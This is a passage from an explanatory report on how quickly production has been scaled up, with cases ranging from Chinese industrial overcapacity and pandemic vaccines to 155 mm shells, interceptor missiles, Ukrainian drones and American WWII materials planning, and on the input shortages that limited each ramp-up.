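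These estimates infer subsidies from costs, so if Chinese yards' costs fell after 2006 for some other reason, the method would count part of that gain as government money. The 18% also excludes benefits outside the industry. Barwick and colleagues calculate that the extra ships cut freight rates by 6% and raised China's trade by about $144 billion a year, though they don't estimate how much of that trade was a gain in welfare. They found some sign that naval shipbuilding benefited too, but no evidence that Chinese yards learned from one another, as the Liberty yards had. The policy failed as an investment in the industry, though a government that wanted ships or military capacity for their own sake might still think it worthwhile.

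### From shortages to excess capacity

During the years of fastest growth, supplies of materials and electricity limited output. Solar firms ran short of purified silicon between about 2005 and 2008, and its price rose more than tenfold because new silicon plants took around two years to build. Silicon became scarce again in 2021 and 2022. Lithium prices also rose roughly tenfold in those two years because demand from battery makers grew faster than mines could increase output. Steelmakers faced expensive iron ore and electricity shortages for much of the 2000s. In each case, high prices eventually brought in enough new supply to end the shortage, and often created a large surplus.

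Demand has since become the main limit on growth, for cement from the mid-2010s, for steel from about 2020, and for solar panels and batteries from about 2023. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's factories could make more than 1,100 gigawatts of solar modules a year by the end of 2024, about twice demand, and that over 80% of that capacity was in China. The slow growth of solar output in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how fast factories could expand if demand were unlimited. The earlier fast growth is better evidence, although some of the plants built then turned out to have no customers.

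Chinese industrial firms used 74.4% of their capacity in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China. Factory prices fell by 2.6% and industrial profits rose by 0.6%. Chinese planners were worried about excess capacity as early as 2009, as Project Syndicate reported at the time, and the government has since tried to close surplus plants in several industries.

Price wars follow because a finished factory costs money even when it stands idle. A firm that can charge enough to cover materials and wages loses less by producing than by stopping, even if it never earns back the cost of the plant. It also hopes its rivals will close first. Local governments prolong the price wars by supporting firms that provide jobs and tax revenue. In May 2025 BYD cut the price of some models by as much as 34%, and other carmakers followed. Many carmakers had also been paying suppliers months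 late, which shifted part of the losses to the suppliers.

The government responded with a campaign against "involution", the Chinese term for exhausting competition that benefits nobody. In June 2025 large carmakers promised to pay suppliers within 60 days, and in July national leaders called for closing outdated plants and ending disorderly price-cutting. Officials pressed silicon producers to cut output and merge. From January 2026 steel exporters needed licences, and in April the government ended the export tax rebate on solar panels and reduced the one on batteries.

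The government also tried to revive demand. The OECD reports that in January 2026 it formally dropped the "three red lines", limits on developers' debts that had helped set off the property slump. Steel had not recovered by the summer. World steel output fell 0.7% in the first half of 2026 because of the decline in China, according to S&P Global's *Global steel output edges up as African surge offsets Mideast drop* (2026).

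## How fast could vaccines, medical supplies, shells and drones be scaled up after 2020?

Chinese factories increased their daily output of face masks twelvefold between the start and end of February 2020. The US Army took four years to raise its output of artillery shells 2.6-fold. Governments treated both shortages as emergencies, but none redirected its whole economy the way the United States did in 1942. Output rose fastest where commercial firms already made the machines and parts.

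### Masks and ventilators

Before the pandemic, China made about half of the world's masks and could produce about 20 million a day. On 1 February 2020, with many workers still away after the Lunar New Year, its factories made fewer than 10 million. By 29 February they were making 116 million a day, according to the state planning agency, which implies a doubling time of eight days. Capacity had grown 5.2-fold, and the remaining factor of 2.3 came from restarting idle machines and running them longer.

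China added mask-making capacity quickly because the machines are small and simple. They fold layers of fabric together and weld on the ear loops. Carmakers and electronics firms set up production lines in their own factories, and BYD was making five million masks a day by mid-March 2020. China exported 224 billion masks between March and December, or about 730 million a day.

Mask makers ran short of melt-blown fabric, the middle layer that does the filtering. Manufacturers make it by blowing molten plastic into very fine fibres, and the equipment is much harder to build than a mask machine. The fabric's price in China rose from around 20,000 yuan a tonne to more than 400,000. The state oil company Sinopec built one production line in twelve days, but it had hundreds of people on the job and already made the plastic. Quality also suffered, so the output figures overstate the number of useful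 masks. The Netherlands recalled 600,000 Chinese masks in March because they fitted badly or filtered poorly.

American production of N95 respirators, which filter better than ordinary masks, grew more slowly. With Pentagon funding for new production lines, 3M, the largest manufacturer, increased its output from 35 million a month in March 2020 to about 95 million a month at the end of the year, doubling roughly every six months.

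The US government relied on the Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 during the Korean War. Under the Act's two main powers over production, the government can make a firm fill government orders before anyone else's, and it can pay for new capacity through grants, loans or promises to buy. In late March 2020 President Trump used the first power to make General Motors build ventilators. The company was already preparing to build them with Ventec, a small manufacturer that made at most a few hundred a month.

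General Motors built ventilators to Ventec's existing design in a converted part of an electronics plant in Kokomo, Indiana, while its buyers found suppliers for several hundred parts. The first ventilators left the plant in mid-April, about a month after the two firms began talking. By early September the plant had delivered all 30,000 the government had ordered for $489 million. Ford and GE Healthcare built another 50,000 of a simpler type under a $336 million contract. This was fast, but output started from a tiny base, and 30,000 ventilators are a small job for a company that makes millions of cars.

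Hospitals used few of the machines. By August 2020 the government had sent out about 15,000 ventilators from its stockpile and still held some 95,000, according to the *Washington Post*. Some of the 15,000 had been bought before the pandemic, so the carmakers supplied fewer than that. Doctors had learned to treat many patients with less invasive forms of oxygen, and a ventilator is of little use without trained staff. The orders still made sense as insurance, because in March forecasters could not rule out a far worse shortage. The episode shows that a large manufacturer can convert a plant within weeks if it has a finished design and the product needs only modest amounts of material.

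### Covid-19 vaccines

Manufacturers made tens of millions of doses of Covid-19 vaccine in 2020 and about 11 billion in 2021. The analytics firm Airfinity counted 413 million doses by early March 2021, and by September the world was making about 1.5 billion a month. Output grew more than 100-fold between the two years mostly because it started near zero, so deliveries of all vaccines are a better measure of the industry's growth. The World Health Organization's *Global Vaccine Market Report 2022* puts these at 5.8 billion doses in 2019 and about 16 billion in 2021, a doubling time of 16 months.

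Demand then fell. People received about nine billion Covid-19 doses in 2021 and four billion in 2022. The Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker, stopped making its main Covid-19 vaccine in December 2021 because it had about 200 million unsold doses. BioNTech and Pfizer supplied 2.6 billion doses in 2021 and about 2 billion in 2022.

Vaccine makers normally wait for trial results before they pay for a large plant, because most candidates fail. Operation Warp Speed, which the US government launched in May 2020, paid companies to build plants and start production while the trials were still running. The government risked losing money on failed vaccines in order to get working ones months sooner. By the end of 2020 it had committed about $13 billion to six vaccine developers, according to GAO. Pfizer took no federal money for its plants, but it had an advance order worth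 $1.95 billion.

The first vaccine was authorized in December 2020, seven months after the US vaccine programme began. By 30 January 2021, Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million doses, 32% of what they had promised the United States by the end of March. The government had backed six vaccines at once because some might not be authorized, and only three had US authorization by the end of February.

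Some of the vaccine capacity came from converting existing plants. In September 2020 BioNTech agreed to buy a plant in Marburg, Germany, from Novartis. The plant already had clean rooms and experienced staff, though it had been making a different kind of product. BioNTech began making vaccine there in February 2021 and shipped the first doses in April, seven months after the deal.

#### Lipids, bags and vials

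Each type of vaccine had its own scarce inputs. The Pfizer and Moderna vaccines consist of messenger RNA, a fragile molecule that carries instructions to cells, wrapped in fats called lipids. Before 2020 hardly any medicines needed these lipids, so only a few firms made them, in small amounts. Pfizer halved its 2020 production target from 100 million doses to 50 million, partly because early batches of raw materials did not meet its standards. Chemical companies then quickly expanded lipid production. The German firm Evonik delivered its first lipids to BioNTech in April 2021, two months after announcing the project.

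Other manufacturers grow their vaccines in living cells, usually inside large sterile plastic bags that line a steel tank. The bags save days of cleaning between batches, but only a handful of companies made them. Priority orders under the Defense Production Act caused problems abroad because they moved some customers to the front of the queue without increasing the supply of bags, so others waited longer. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute publicly asked President Biden to lift what he called an embargo on raw materials, and in June the White House removed the priority ratings for three vaccines that were not yet in use in the United States. GAO had also found delays inside the country, where one vaccine factory waited four to twelve weeks for supplies that normally shipped within a week.

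The last stage of vaccine production is filling sterile vials, and there were too few filling lines. Moderna eased this shortage by putting more vaccine in each vial. In April 2021 American regulators let it raise the maximum from 10 doses to 15, so a line could fill up to 50% more doses without running faster.

#### The Baltimore plant

In June 2020 the US government committed $628 million to reserve and expand capacity at a Baltimore plant owned by the contractor Emergent BioSolutions. A federal official warned that month that the plant did not have enough trained staff. Emergent still made both Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's vaccines there. Each contains a modified virus, and in early 2021 AstraZeneca's virus got into a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine. Emergent had to discard material for up to 15 million doses.

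Inspectors found poor cleaning and badly trained workers, and production stopped from April until late July. Congressional investigators later estimated that nearly 400 million doses' worth of vaccine from the plant went to waste. Liberty ships whose hulls cracked after hasty welding could still sail after repairs, but contaminated vaccine is useless, so a producer that sacrifices quality for speed may end up with no usable output.

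#### What was extra capacity worth?

*Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo et al., 2021) estimated that capacity for three billion courses a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or about $5,800 per course, while governments were paying $6 to $40. Capacity for another billion courses would have completed widespread vaccination more than four months sooner and added benefits of $576 to $989 per course. The value per course falls because the first courses go to the people most at risk.

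The gap between price and value explains why companies built too little capacity on their own. Ordinary contracts made this worse. If a government orders 600 million doses, a plant that makes 50 million a month fills the order in a year, and one twice the size fills it in six months. The larger plant costs more, but the company earns the same revenue. Castillo and colleagues therefore recommended paying for capacity instead of doses, and also investing in inputs. The dollar figures depend on assumptions about the pandemic's length and monthly damage. Even if they are ten times too high, the extra capacity would have been worth more than the price of the vaccine. But a buyer could not have obtained that capacity at once, because a new plant would have competed with existing ones for scarce bags and lipids.

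### American artillery shells

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 suddenly increased demand for 155 mm shells, the standard heavy artillery round of NATO armies. The United States sent Ukraine more than three million of them. Before the invasion, American factories made about as many shells as the Army and Marine Corps fired in training, according to Breaking Defense's *Army ‘hitting stride’ with 155mm production* (2025).

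| Date | US shells per month |
|---|---|
| Early 2022 | 14,000 |
| 2023 | over 28,000 |
| Late 2024 | 40,000 |
| July 2025 | 40,000 |
| March 2026 | 36,000 |

The 2023 figure comes from Shephard Media's *US Army is close to producing 80,000 155mm shells per month*, the July 2025 figure from Minadeo's *Army's 155mm production rate stalls* (2025), and the latest from the Pentagon inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoW's Capability and Capacity to Produce 155-Millimeter Artillery Ammunition* (July 2026). Shell output doubled about every 21 months until late 2024 and then stopped growing, so the doubling time over the whole four years was three years. By comparison, total American munitions output doubled in just over six months between 1941 and 1942.

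The Army's goal was to make 100,000 shells a month by October 2025, which required doubling production every 15 or 16 months. Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025) reported that in June 2025 the Army still expected to miss that date by only a few months and to make more than a million shells the following year. At the March 2026 rate, it would make 432,000 a year. Money was not the main obstacle. The Army spent $4.5 billion on producing these shells between February 2022 and September 2025, according to Vandiver (2026).

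#### Four plants and one bottleneck

A shell passes through several stages. One plant forges and machines the steel body, another fills it with explosive and packs it, and others make the propelling charge that fires it from the gun. Since every round needs all of these, the slowest stage sets the pace:

finished rounds per month = the smallest of (bodies, filling capacity, propelling charges, fuzes).

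The slowest stage is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage sets the rate of output at a given moment. In March 2026 it was steel bodies, as the inspectors' statement in Army Times (2026) confirms. Breaking Defense's *Army well short of 155mm ammo production goal* (2026) gives the output of each plant:

| Plant | Planned bodies per month | Actual, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wilkes-Barre, Pennsylvania | 21,000 | 21,000 |
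| Scranton, Pennsylvania | 35,000 | 15,000 |
| Ingersoll, Canada | 15,000 | about 10,000 |
| Mesquite, Texas | 30,000 | 0 |
| Total | 101,000 | about 46,000 |

In February 2026 Brent Ingraham, the Army's head of acquisition, told Congress that the Army could make 56,000 shells a month (Breaking Defense, 2026), but the inspectors later found that it was making only 36,000. The two Pennsylvania plants together were supposed to make 56,000 shell bodies a month and actually made 36,000, so Ingraham was probably quoting planned capacity, though neither source confirms it.

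The Mesquite plant accounts for the largest part of the shortfall. The Army ordered it in November 2022 from General Dynamics, which had made shell bodies at Scranton for twenty years. Ordering new machines for the current shell would have taken a long time, so the company proposed adapting available equipment designed for an older shell that was slightly shorter and lighter. Army officials called this a "high-risk, high-reward opportunity", according to *New $500M Artillery Shell Plant Failed To Produce Any 155mm Parts* (Altman 2026). General Dynamics missed its first milestones within seven months. The Army held an opening ceremony in May 2024, but by March 2026 the $469 million plant had not made one shell body that met the specifications.

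In mid-2026 General Dynamics agreed to invest more of its own money, reportedly $200 million, and to replace the Turkish equipment. The Army cut its plan for the site from three lines to two, which together would make 20,000 shell bodies a month. It hopes to get another 9,000 a month from other suppliers by December 2028. With the 71,000 planned at the other three plants, the total would finally reach 100,000. In early 2023 the Army was aiming for 85,000 a month by 2028, so the more ambitious schedule that followed may have gained little time.

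Altman also reports that the Army will be able to fill and pack 140,000 shells a month by December 2027. A new plant in Camden, Arkansas, should handle 50,000 of these, according to the U.S. Army's *New production facility opens to streamline Army artillery production*. Another in Parsons, Kansas, will add 12,000 and cost the Army $36 million, according to the U.S. Army's *US Army, industry partner open new artillery assembly facility*. Much of that capacity will go unused unless the supply of steel shell bodies also grows.

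#### Old plants and imported propellant

Most American ammunition plants date from the Second World War. Major General John Reim, who ran ammunition production for the armed services, told Breaking Defense in October 2025 that each was built to make one product in enormous quantities and is inefficient at making smaller quantities. Trouble upgrading old equipment caused the shortfall at Scranton. New machinery often comes from a few specialised foreign firms with long waiting lists. Doug Bush, Reim's civilian superior in the early years of the production increase, told Defense Daily and other outlets that building new factories with advanced machine tools was the only way to expand.

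Propelling charges were another constraint. They need nitrocellulose, an explosive material made by treating cotton or wood fibre with acid. The United States could not make the required grade and imported it from France, the Czech Republic, South Korea and Canada. The Army revived an older type of charge that uses a different grade, and opened two plants to make it in Illinois and Florida. Changing a product to avoid a scarce input can be much faster than expanding the input's supply.

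Explosives were slow to expand for a similar reason. The United States had stopped making TNT in 1986 and bought most of it from a single Polish company. In November 2024 the Army ordered a new TNT plant in Kentucky for $435 million and expects it to open in 2028. Roaten had already reported, in *Energetics, propellants limiting factor for army munitions goals despite funding*, that according to an Army official, explosives and propellant production was taking a long time to start up even with funding.

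### European shells and the wait for long contracts

Europe had more plants than the United States but no single buyer. In March 2023 the European Union promised Ukraine a million shells within a year, and it delivered about 524,000 by the deadline. The European Commission estimated that yearly production capacity had grown from around 300,000 shells at the time of the invasion to one million in January 2024, and it set a target of two million for the end of 2025. Journalists who investigated these figures in 2024 concluded that actual output was far lower than the estimated capacity.

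Like American aircraft makers in 1940, European shell manufacturers were reluctant to build plants that might soon run out of orders. They wanted multi-year contracts, but most governments at first bought shells through annual budgets. Extra money therefore raised prices before it raised output. In 2023 NATO's most senior military officer, Admiral Rob Bauer, said the price of a 155 mm shell had risen from about €2,000 to €8,000.

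The German company Rheinmetall expanded the most, from about 70,000 artillery shells in 2022 to a capacity of about 750,000 a year in 2025. Much of that increase came from buying the Spanish manufacturer Expal in 2023, which added nothing to Europe's total. Rheinmetall's new plant at Unterlüß in northern Germany is better evidence of how fast production can grow. It opened in August 2025, 18 months after work began. Rheinmetall planned to make 25,000 shells there in the first year, 140,000 in 2026 and 350,000 in 2027, so it expected reaching full output to take about as long as building the plant.

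Denain and Rivière put the growth of combined American and European output at about 70% a year, much higher than the American figures alone support. American output grew by an average of 26% a year between early 2022 and March 2026.

### Why some missiles grew faster than others

Guided missiles have many more parts than shells, yet production of one of the most complex grew fastest. Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base*, a study from the National Defense University, compared four types that the United States sent to Ukraine:

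| Missile | American orders before 2022 | Output, 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|
| Stinger (anti-aircraft) | none for 18 years | new missiles not expected before mid-2026 |
| Javelin (anti-tank) | barely enough to keep the line open | up 14% |
| GMLRS (guided rocket) | over 26,000 in 2017–21, including foreign orders | up 40% |
| PAC-3 MSE (Patriot interceptor) | over 1,000 in 2015–21 | up more than 100% |

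The government ordered replacement Stingers within 20 days of receiving the money, under a $624 million contract. But several parts of the missile's guidance system were no longer on sale, so engineers had to redesign them. Most of the people who knew how to assemble the missile by hand had retired. A shortage of solid rocket motors, which have almost no civilian buyers, held back Javelin output. The Patriot line, by contrast, was already busy. Its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, expanded the factory between 2019 and late 2022.

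Loidolt concludes that orders placed before the crisis, not the emergency measures that followed, determined which missiles could be made faster. Four cases are too few to prove this, and the Army may have ordered most heavily the missiles that were easiest to produce. But the explanation is consistent with construction times, since if expanding a missile factory takes three years, money approved in 2022 could hardly raise output by 2024. The Pentagon had likewise found in a 1982 exercise that a six-month surge would increase production only negligibly.

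Cancian, Saxton and colleagues (2020), in *Industrial Mobilization*, calculated that replacing the American stock of major weapons would take an average of 13.8 years at normal production rates and 8.4 years at surge rates. Running existing factories for longer hours would therefore raise output by only about two thirds.

#### After the war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. In the first five weeks, American and allied forces fired at least 1,700 Patriot interceptors, nearly three years' production at the existing rate of 600 a year, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Scaling Patriot Production* (2026).

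Production of PAC-3 MSE interceptors was already growing. Lockheed Martin made 380 in 2023, according to Shephard Media's *Lockheed Martin to increase PAC-3 MSE production by 70%*, and 620 in 2025, according to The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin to Bring PAC-3 MSE Interceptor's Production to 2,000 per Year* (2026). In January 2026, before the war, the company agreed to raise the rate to 2,000 a year. *How Quickly Can the DOD Rebuild and Recast the Munitions Industrial Base?*, an August 2026 analysis by CSIS, a Washington research institute, gives 2030 as the date for that target. The doubling time was just under three years between 2023 and 2025 and would be about the same between 2025 and 2030, so the plan would sustain the recent growth rate without raising it.

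In July the Pentagon gave Lockheed Martin a contract worth up to $58.6 billion for Patriot interceptors. A June contract, worth up to $35 billion, is meant to raise output of THAAD, a longer-range interceptor, from 96 a year to 400. The company has committed more than $9 billion to new capacity. Much of the government's money is still uncertain, because 92% of the 3,203 Patriot interceptors in the 2027 budget request depend on a separate spending bill that Congress may not pass.

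Suppliers have to expand at the same pace. Rocket motors were one of the main limits on Patriot output until new production largely removed that limit by 2025, according to Army Recognition. Each interceptor also needs a seeker, the radar in its nose that finds the target. Boeing (2026) announced a seven-year agreement in April to triple its seeker output. Manufacturing lead times for the most advanced missiles run from 25 to 51 months, so hardly any interceptors ordered after the war began will arrive before 2028. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, was more optimistic. He told Congress in April that manufacturers would need one to two years to scale up, but that this would not be soon enough, according to Fox News' *US blockade slashes Iran revenue by millions daily as economic pressure builds*.

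The Pentagon is also buying simpler weapons that it can get sooner. In May 2026, the arms company Anduril agreed to supply ground-launched cruise missiles, with the first 1,000 due in 2027, whereas a Tomahawk cruise missile takes 34 months from contract to first delivery. CSIS cautions that the new firms have yet to show they can produce at this scale.

Other programmes remain far behind schedule. In December inspectors reported that the contractor for a new tank shell had delivered only 1.5% of the rounds due between 2021 and 2026 (Peck 2026, *Production delays snag the US Army's new 120mm tank shell*). GAO had warned in November that the Pentagon had no overarching plan connecting munitions production and funding to its needs (Peck 2026, *Pentagon lacks 'overarching plan' for munitions production, watchdog warns*).

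### Ukraine's drones

Ukraine's drone production grew much faster than any Western munition after 2022. Most of these drones are small first-person-view (FPV) models, which a pilot steers into a target through a video link. Ukrainian officials have given these approximate totals for drones of all kinds:

| Year | Drones made | Annual multiplier | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | a few thousand | – | – |
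| 2023 | 300,000 | over 50 | about 2 months |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | 7.3 | 4 months |
| 2025 | 4 million | 1.8 | 14 months |

The first multiplier is large almost entirely because production started from a low base. The figures are rough, because wartime officials have reasons to exaggerate and volunteers who build drones at home are hard to count. Denain and Rivière's much lower multiplier of 1.32 covers FPV drones worldwide, so it does not contradict these figures.

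Small workshops could start making FPV drones within weeks. Each drone has a carbon-fibre frame, four motors with propellers, a battery, a camera, a radio and a few circuit boards. A person can learn to solder and assemble these at a kitchen table, and online courses taught thousands of Ukrainians to do so. Officials counted seven drone manufacturers at the start of the full-scale invasion and about 500 three years later. Unlike Ford's assembly line at Willow Run, the workshops could also change a design within days when Russian jamming made a radio frequency useless.

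Workshops could grow this quickly because Chinese factories already made the parts in huge numbers for hobbyists and camera drones. Ukraine mostly scaled up assembly. Its manufacturers depended heavily on China for motors, batteries, cameras and the magnets inside the motors, and Russia bought from many of the same suppliers. China restricted exports of some drones and parts from September 2023 and widened the controls a year later, causing delays and raising prices. Ukrainian firms have since begun making more parts themselves. In March 2025 one company, Vyriy, delivered 1,000 FPV drones that it said contained no Chinese components.

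Money also limited production. For 2025, Ukraine's defence ministry planned to spend about 110 billion hryvnias ($2.6 billion) on 4.5 million FPV drones, or less than $600 each. Manufacturers could have built more than the state could afford, so some European governments, led by Denmark, started paying Ukrainian factories directly instead of sending weapons from their own stocks.

The number of drones makes the scale-up look larger than it was. Two million FPV drones, at about a kilogram each without explosives, weigh about 2,000 tonnes. At its March 2026 rate, the United States would make 432,000 shells a year, weighing about 20,000 tonnes. Building millions of light drones from parts that another country already mass-produces is a much smaller industrial task than forging the steel and making the explosives for that many shells.

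The United States now hopes to match some of this speed. In December 2025 the Pentagon began a $1.1 billion programme to field about 340,000 small drones by the end of 2027. It has also bought 13,000 Merops drones, which cost less than $10,000 each, to shoot down Iranian attack drones. An American firm designed the Merops, and Ukrainian troops had already tested it in combat.

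## What stopped these ramps from going faster?

Output of some individual products doubled in about six months, but no whole economy in the table below doubled in less than about seven years. The last column lists the input that seems to have limited production most. This choice is a judgement, because the main constraint often changed within a year.

| Case | Product | Years | Annual multiplier | Doubling time | Binding constraint |
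|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Merchant ships (deadweight) | 1941–43 | 4.2 | 6 months | Berths and cranes, then steel plate |
| United States | Aircraft (weight) | 1939–44 | 2.3 | 10 months | Plants and tools, then materials, then workers |
| United States | All munitions | 1941–44 | 1.9 | 13 months | The same sequence |
| Soviet Union | Tanks | 1941–42 | 3.7 | 6 months | Steel, fuel and food |
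| Soviet Union | Steel | 1928–40 | 1.13 | 5.7 years | Imported machinery, time to build |
| Japan | Steel | 1951–73 | 1.14 | 5.2 years | Foreign currency |
| South Korea | Steel | 1973–80 | 1.3 | 2.5 years | Foreign loans, time to build |
| China | Steel | 2000–10 | 1.17 | 4.3 years | Iron ore and electricity |
| China | Lithium-ion batteries | 2020–22 | 2.2 | 11 months | Lithium |
| World | All vaccines | 2019–21 | 1.7 | 16 months | Lipids, sterile bags, filling lines |
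| Ukraine | Drones | 2023–25 | 3.7 | 6 months | Money and Chinese parts |
| United States | 155 mm shells | 2022–26 | 1.26 | 3 years | Steel shell bodies |
| United States | Whole economy | 1941–44 | 1.07 | 11 years | Workers |
| Soviet Union | Whole economy | 1940–42 | 0.81 | falling | Lost territory, food |
| Japan | Whole economy | mid-1950s–73 | 1.10 | 7–8 years | Foreign currency |
| China | Whole economy | 1978–2010 | 1.10 | 7 years | Materials and electricity |

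War production made up 2% of American output in 1939, 10% in 1941 and 40% in 1943, according to *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization*. From 40%, shifting the rest of the economy to war production, leaving civilians nothing, could have raised it at most 2.5-fold. After that, it could have grown only as fast as the economy.

### Why output follows the scarcest input

Suppose a factory has enough machines to make 100 trucks a month, enough steel for 150 and enough workers for 180. The owner doubles the machines, then the steel, then the workforce.

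| | Machines allow | Steel allows | Workers allow | Trucks made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 150 | 180 | 100 |
| Machines doubled | 200 | 150 | 180 | 150 |
| Steel doubled too | 200 | 300 | 180 | 180 |
| Workers doubled too | 200 | 300 | 360 | 200 |

Doubling the machines raises output only from 100 trucks to 150, because steel runs short. Doubling the steel raises it to 180 before workers run short, and doubling the workers raises it to 200 before machines run short again. Output doubles only after the owner has doubled all three. Extra steel would not have raised output at the start, but once the new machines arrive, it is the only input that would.

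Real manufacturers have more flexibility than this because they can substitute one input for another, but substitution can shift a shortage to another input. American firms used lead in place of scarcer metals such as tin, zinc and aluminium, and the government's lead stockpile fell from 265,000 tons in April 1943 to 90,000 at the end of 1944.

The War Production Board described a similar sequence in the American economy as a whole. After the fall of France in 1940, the country was short of factories and machine tools. When the tools arrived, factories could use more metal than the mills could make. When the mills caught up, parts such as bearings and valves ran short. By the spring of 1944, shortages of workers and a few common parts limited production.

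### Machine tools

Making nearly every weapon required machine tools, and so did making the tools themselves. According to American Machinist, officials wanted new plants but did not realise the buildings would be useless without tools. The figures below show deliveries or output in dollars. The first comes from Time's *$2,000,000,000 Worth of Tools*. The rest come from the builders' trade association, as reported in Time's *Tooling up for 44-54?*.

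| Year | Machine tools ($ million) | Annual multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 200 | – |
| 1940 | 450 | 2.3 |
| 1941 | 775 | 1.7 |
| 1942 (forecast) | 1,500 | 1.9 |

If the builders met their forecast, output rose 7.5-fold in three years and doubled about once a year. Production peaked in 1942.

Potter says yearly output rose 50-fold during the war, which these figures don't support. The Senate Select Committee on Small Business' *Machine-Tool Shortages* (1952) says the industry raised output to more than ten times its prewar average within three years. That agrees with the trade association, which called the 1942 forecast ten normal years' work. In December 1942 the War Production Board announced a higher figure, fifteen times 1939 output, according to the Wairarapa Times-Age's *Machine Tools* (1942). But the Board also said builders would need nine months to fill just over a billion dollars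 of orders. That implies about $1.3 billion a year, less than seven times the 1939 figure.

A 50-fold rise to $1.5 billion would have had to start from $30 million. The only plausible time for a base that low is the worst of the Depression, since NBER's *Machine Tool Shipments Index, Value for United States* fell by 87% between 1929 and 1932. Measuring the rise from that base would count recovery from the Depression as growth.

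Even a tenfold rise was remarkable for the machine tool industry. In 1952 it had about 300 companies, typically with 200 to 250 employees each, and in a normal year they together sold about as much as one large carmaker did in a month. Their work required great precision, so they could not train new staff quickly. They also had good reason to fear expansion. Machine tools last for many years, so a burst of orders is usually followed by a slump, as happened after 1945. When the Korean War began in 1950, the industry was again too small. A Houston manufacturer ordered a lathe that September for delivery the following May, and the builder postponed delivery five times, eventually to June 1952.

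The firms that expanded early did best. One large builder, Cincinnati Milling Machine, decided to enlarge its works during the 1938 recession and had doubled its floor space by the attack on Pearl Harbor. In 1942 it made 17,511 machines, one in twelve of the American total, according to American Machinist's *Machining for freedom*.

Machine tools also took a long time to affect the fighting. Time magazine reported in 1942 that most weapons then in use had come from plants that opened in 1941 with tools ordered in late 1940. It expected the tools made in 1942 to produce weapons that would be used in combat in late 1943 or 1944.

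### Metals, and too many orders for them

The three main metals responded very differently to the war.

| | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium ingot (million pounds) | 807 | 1,413 | 2,361 | 2,179 |
| Steel ingot (million short tons) | 83 | 86 | 89 | 90 |
| Refined copper (thousand short tons) | 1,296 | 1,402 | 1,402 | 1,313 |

Aluminium output could grow fast because it started small and the government paid for new plants. By late 1943 there was too much aluminium, and during 1944 producers shut about half their ingot capacity. Copper output hardly grew. Under a scheme that began in 1942, mines received the legal maximum price up to a quota and a premium for anything above it, so they could afford to dig poorer ore. The premiums for copper, lead and zinc cost $82 million in 1944, but American copper output still fell that year as mines lost workers. Imports and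 scrap made up much of the difference.

New plants also made the metal shortage worse before they relieved it, because building them used steel that could have gone into tanks. In 1942 the country spent $21.8 billion on building and equipping new facilities, more than two thirds of the value of that year's munitions.

At first officials shared out materials by ranking contracts, and suppliers had to fill the highest-ranked orders first. But no official wanted to be blamed for a late weapon, so they gave too many contracts the top rank, A-1. Contractors could also pass their rank on to their own suppliers, which added to the number of top-ranked orders. Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, describe how an A-1 rating came to allow a contractor only to look for materials, with no guarantee of getting them. The government then divided A-1 into ten grades and later added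 ranks above it.

### The feasibility dispute

The military had ordered more than the economy could make, and no ranking could have solved that. Simon Kuznets and Robert Nathan, economists at the War Production Board, set out to measure the excess. Kuznets had done much to create modern national income statistics, and Nathan chaired the Board's Planning Committee. Edelstein (2001), in *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II*, reports that they tested the military's demands against estimates of GNP and the labour force. In outline, they estimated what the country could produce if nearly everyone available had a job, subtracted what civilians and essential industries needed, and compared the remainder with the military's orders.

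The services wanted enough equipment to invade Europe in 1943. By the autumn of 1942 their programme for the following year came to about $93 billion, but the Board's economists thought about $75 billion was possible. Brehon Somervell, the general in charge of Army supply, rejected the economists' analysis and wrote that it should be hidden from "thoughtful men". His allies included the under-secretary of war and the Navy's head of procurement, according to the Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of a book on the dispute.

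There was a reasonable argument for ordering more than factories could produce. A plant manager who delivered 80 aircraft when asked for 100 might have delivered only 70 if asked for 80. For this reason, the government deliberately set aircraft schedules too high in 1942 and 1943. It stopped doing so for most models in 1944.

Excessive orders can reduce the number of finished weapons. Suppose a tank hull and a tank engine take the same amount of metal, and a country has enough metal to make 150 of these parts. If it orders 100 tanks, the hull makers may get enough metal for 90 hulls and the engine makers enough for 60 engines, so the army receives 60 tanks and has 30 hulls without engines. If it orders only 75 tanks, there is enough metal for every hull and engine, and the army could receive all 75.

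The economists largely got their way in November 1942, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut the 1943 programme to about $80 billion, mostly by postponing deliveries. The Board later valued the munitions and war construction of 1943 at $65 billion in August 1943 prices. The two totals may not cover exactly the same items, and the services cut some orders during the year, but nothing in the result suggests that the economists had been too pessimistic. The Board still abolished Nathan's committee in June 1943.

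### How the Controlled Materials Plan worked

The Board announced the Controlled Materials Plan in November 1942, began a trial in April 1943 and made it compulsory in July. It rationed only steel, copper and aluminium. Planners reasoned that almost every weapon contained at least one of these metals, so an agency that received less metal would have to order fewer engines, fewer bearings and less labour as well. For each quarter of the year, the plan worked as follows:

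1. Seven agencies, including the Army, the Navy and the one for civilian supplies, told the Board how much of each metal their programmes needed.
2. The Board estimated how much the mills would produce.
3. A committee at the Board divided the metal among the agencies, which had to shrink their programmes to fit.
4. Each agency divided its share among its main contractors and gave each of them an allotment number, which served as a ration ticket.
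5. The contractors passed part of their allotments to their suppliers, who put the number on their orders to the mills.
6. The mills filled the orders and reported their shipments to the Board.

Makers of standard parts, such as motors and bolts, sold to too many customers for this chain to work, so they received metal directly from the Board. Anyone who cheated risked a year in prison and a $10,000 fine.

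In the last quarter of 1943 the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, and the Board expected a supply of about 15.4 million. It allotted 16.9 million, more than it expected the mills to make, because some allotments always went unused, for instance when a plant lacked the workers to use its steel.

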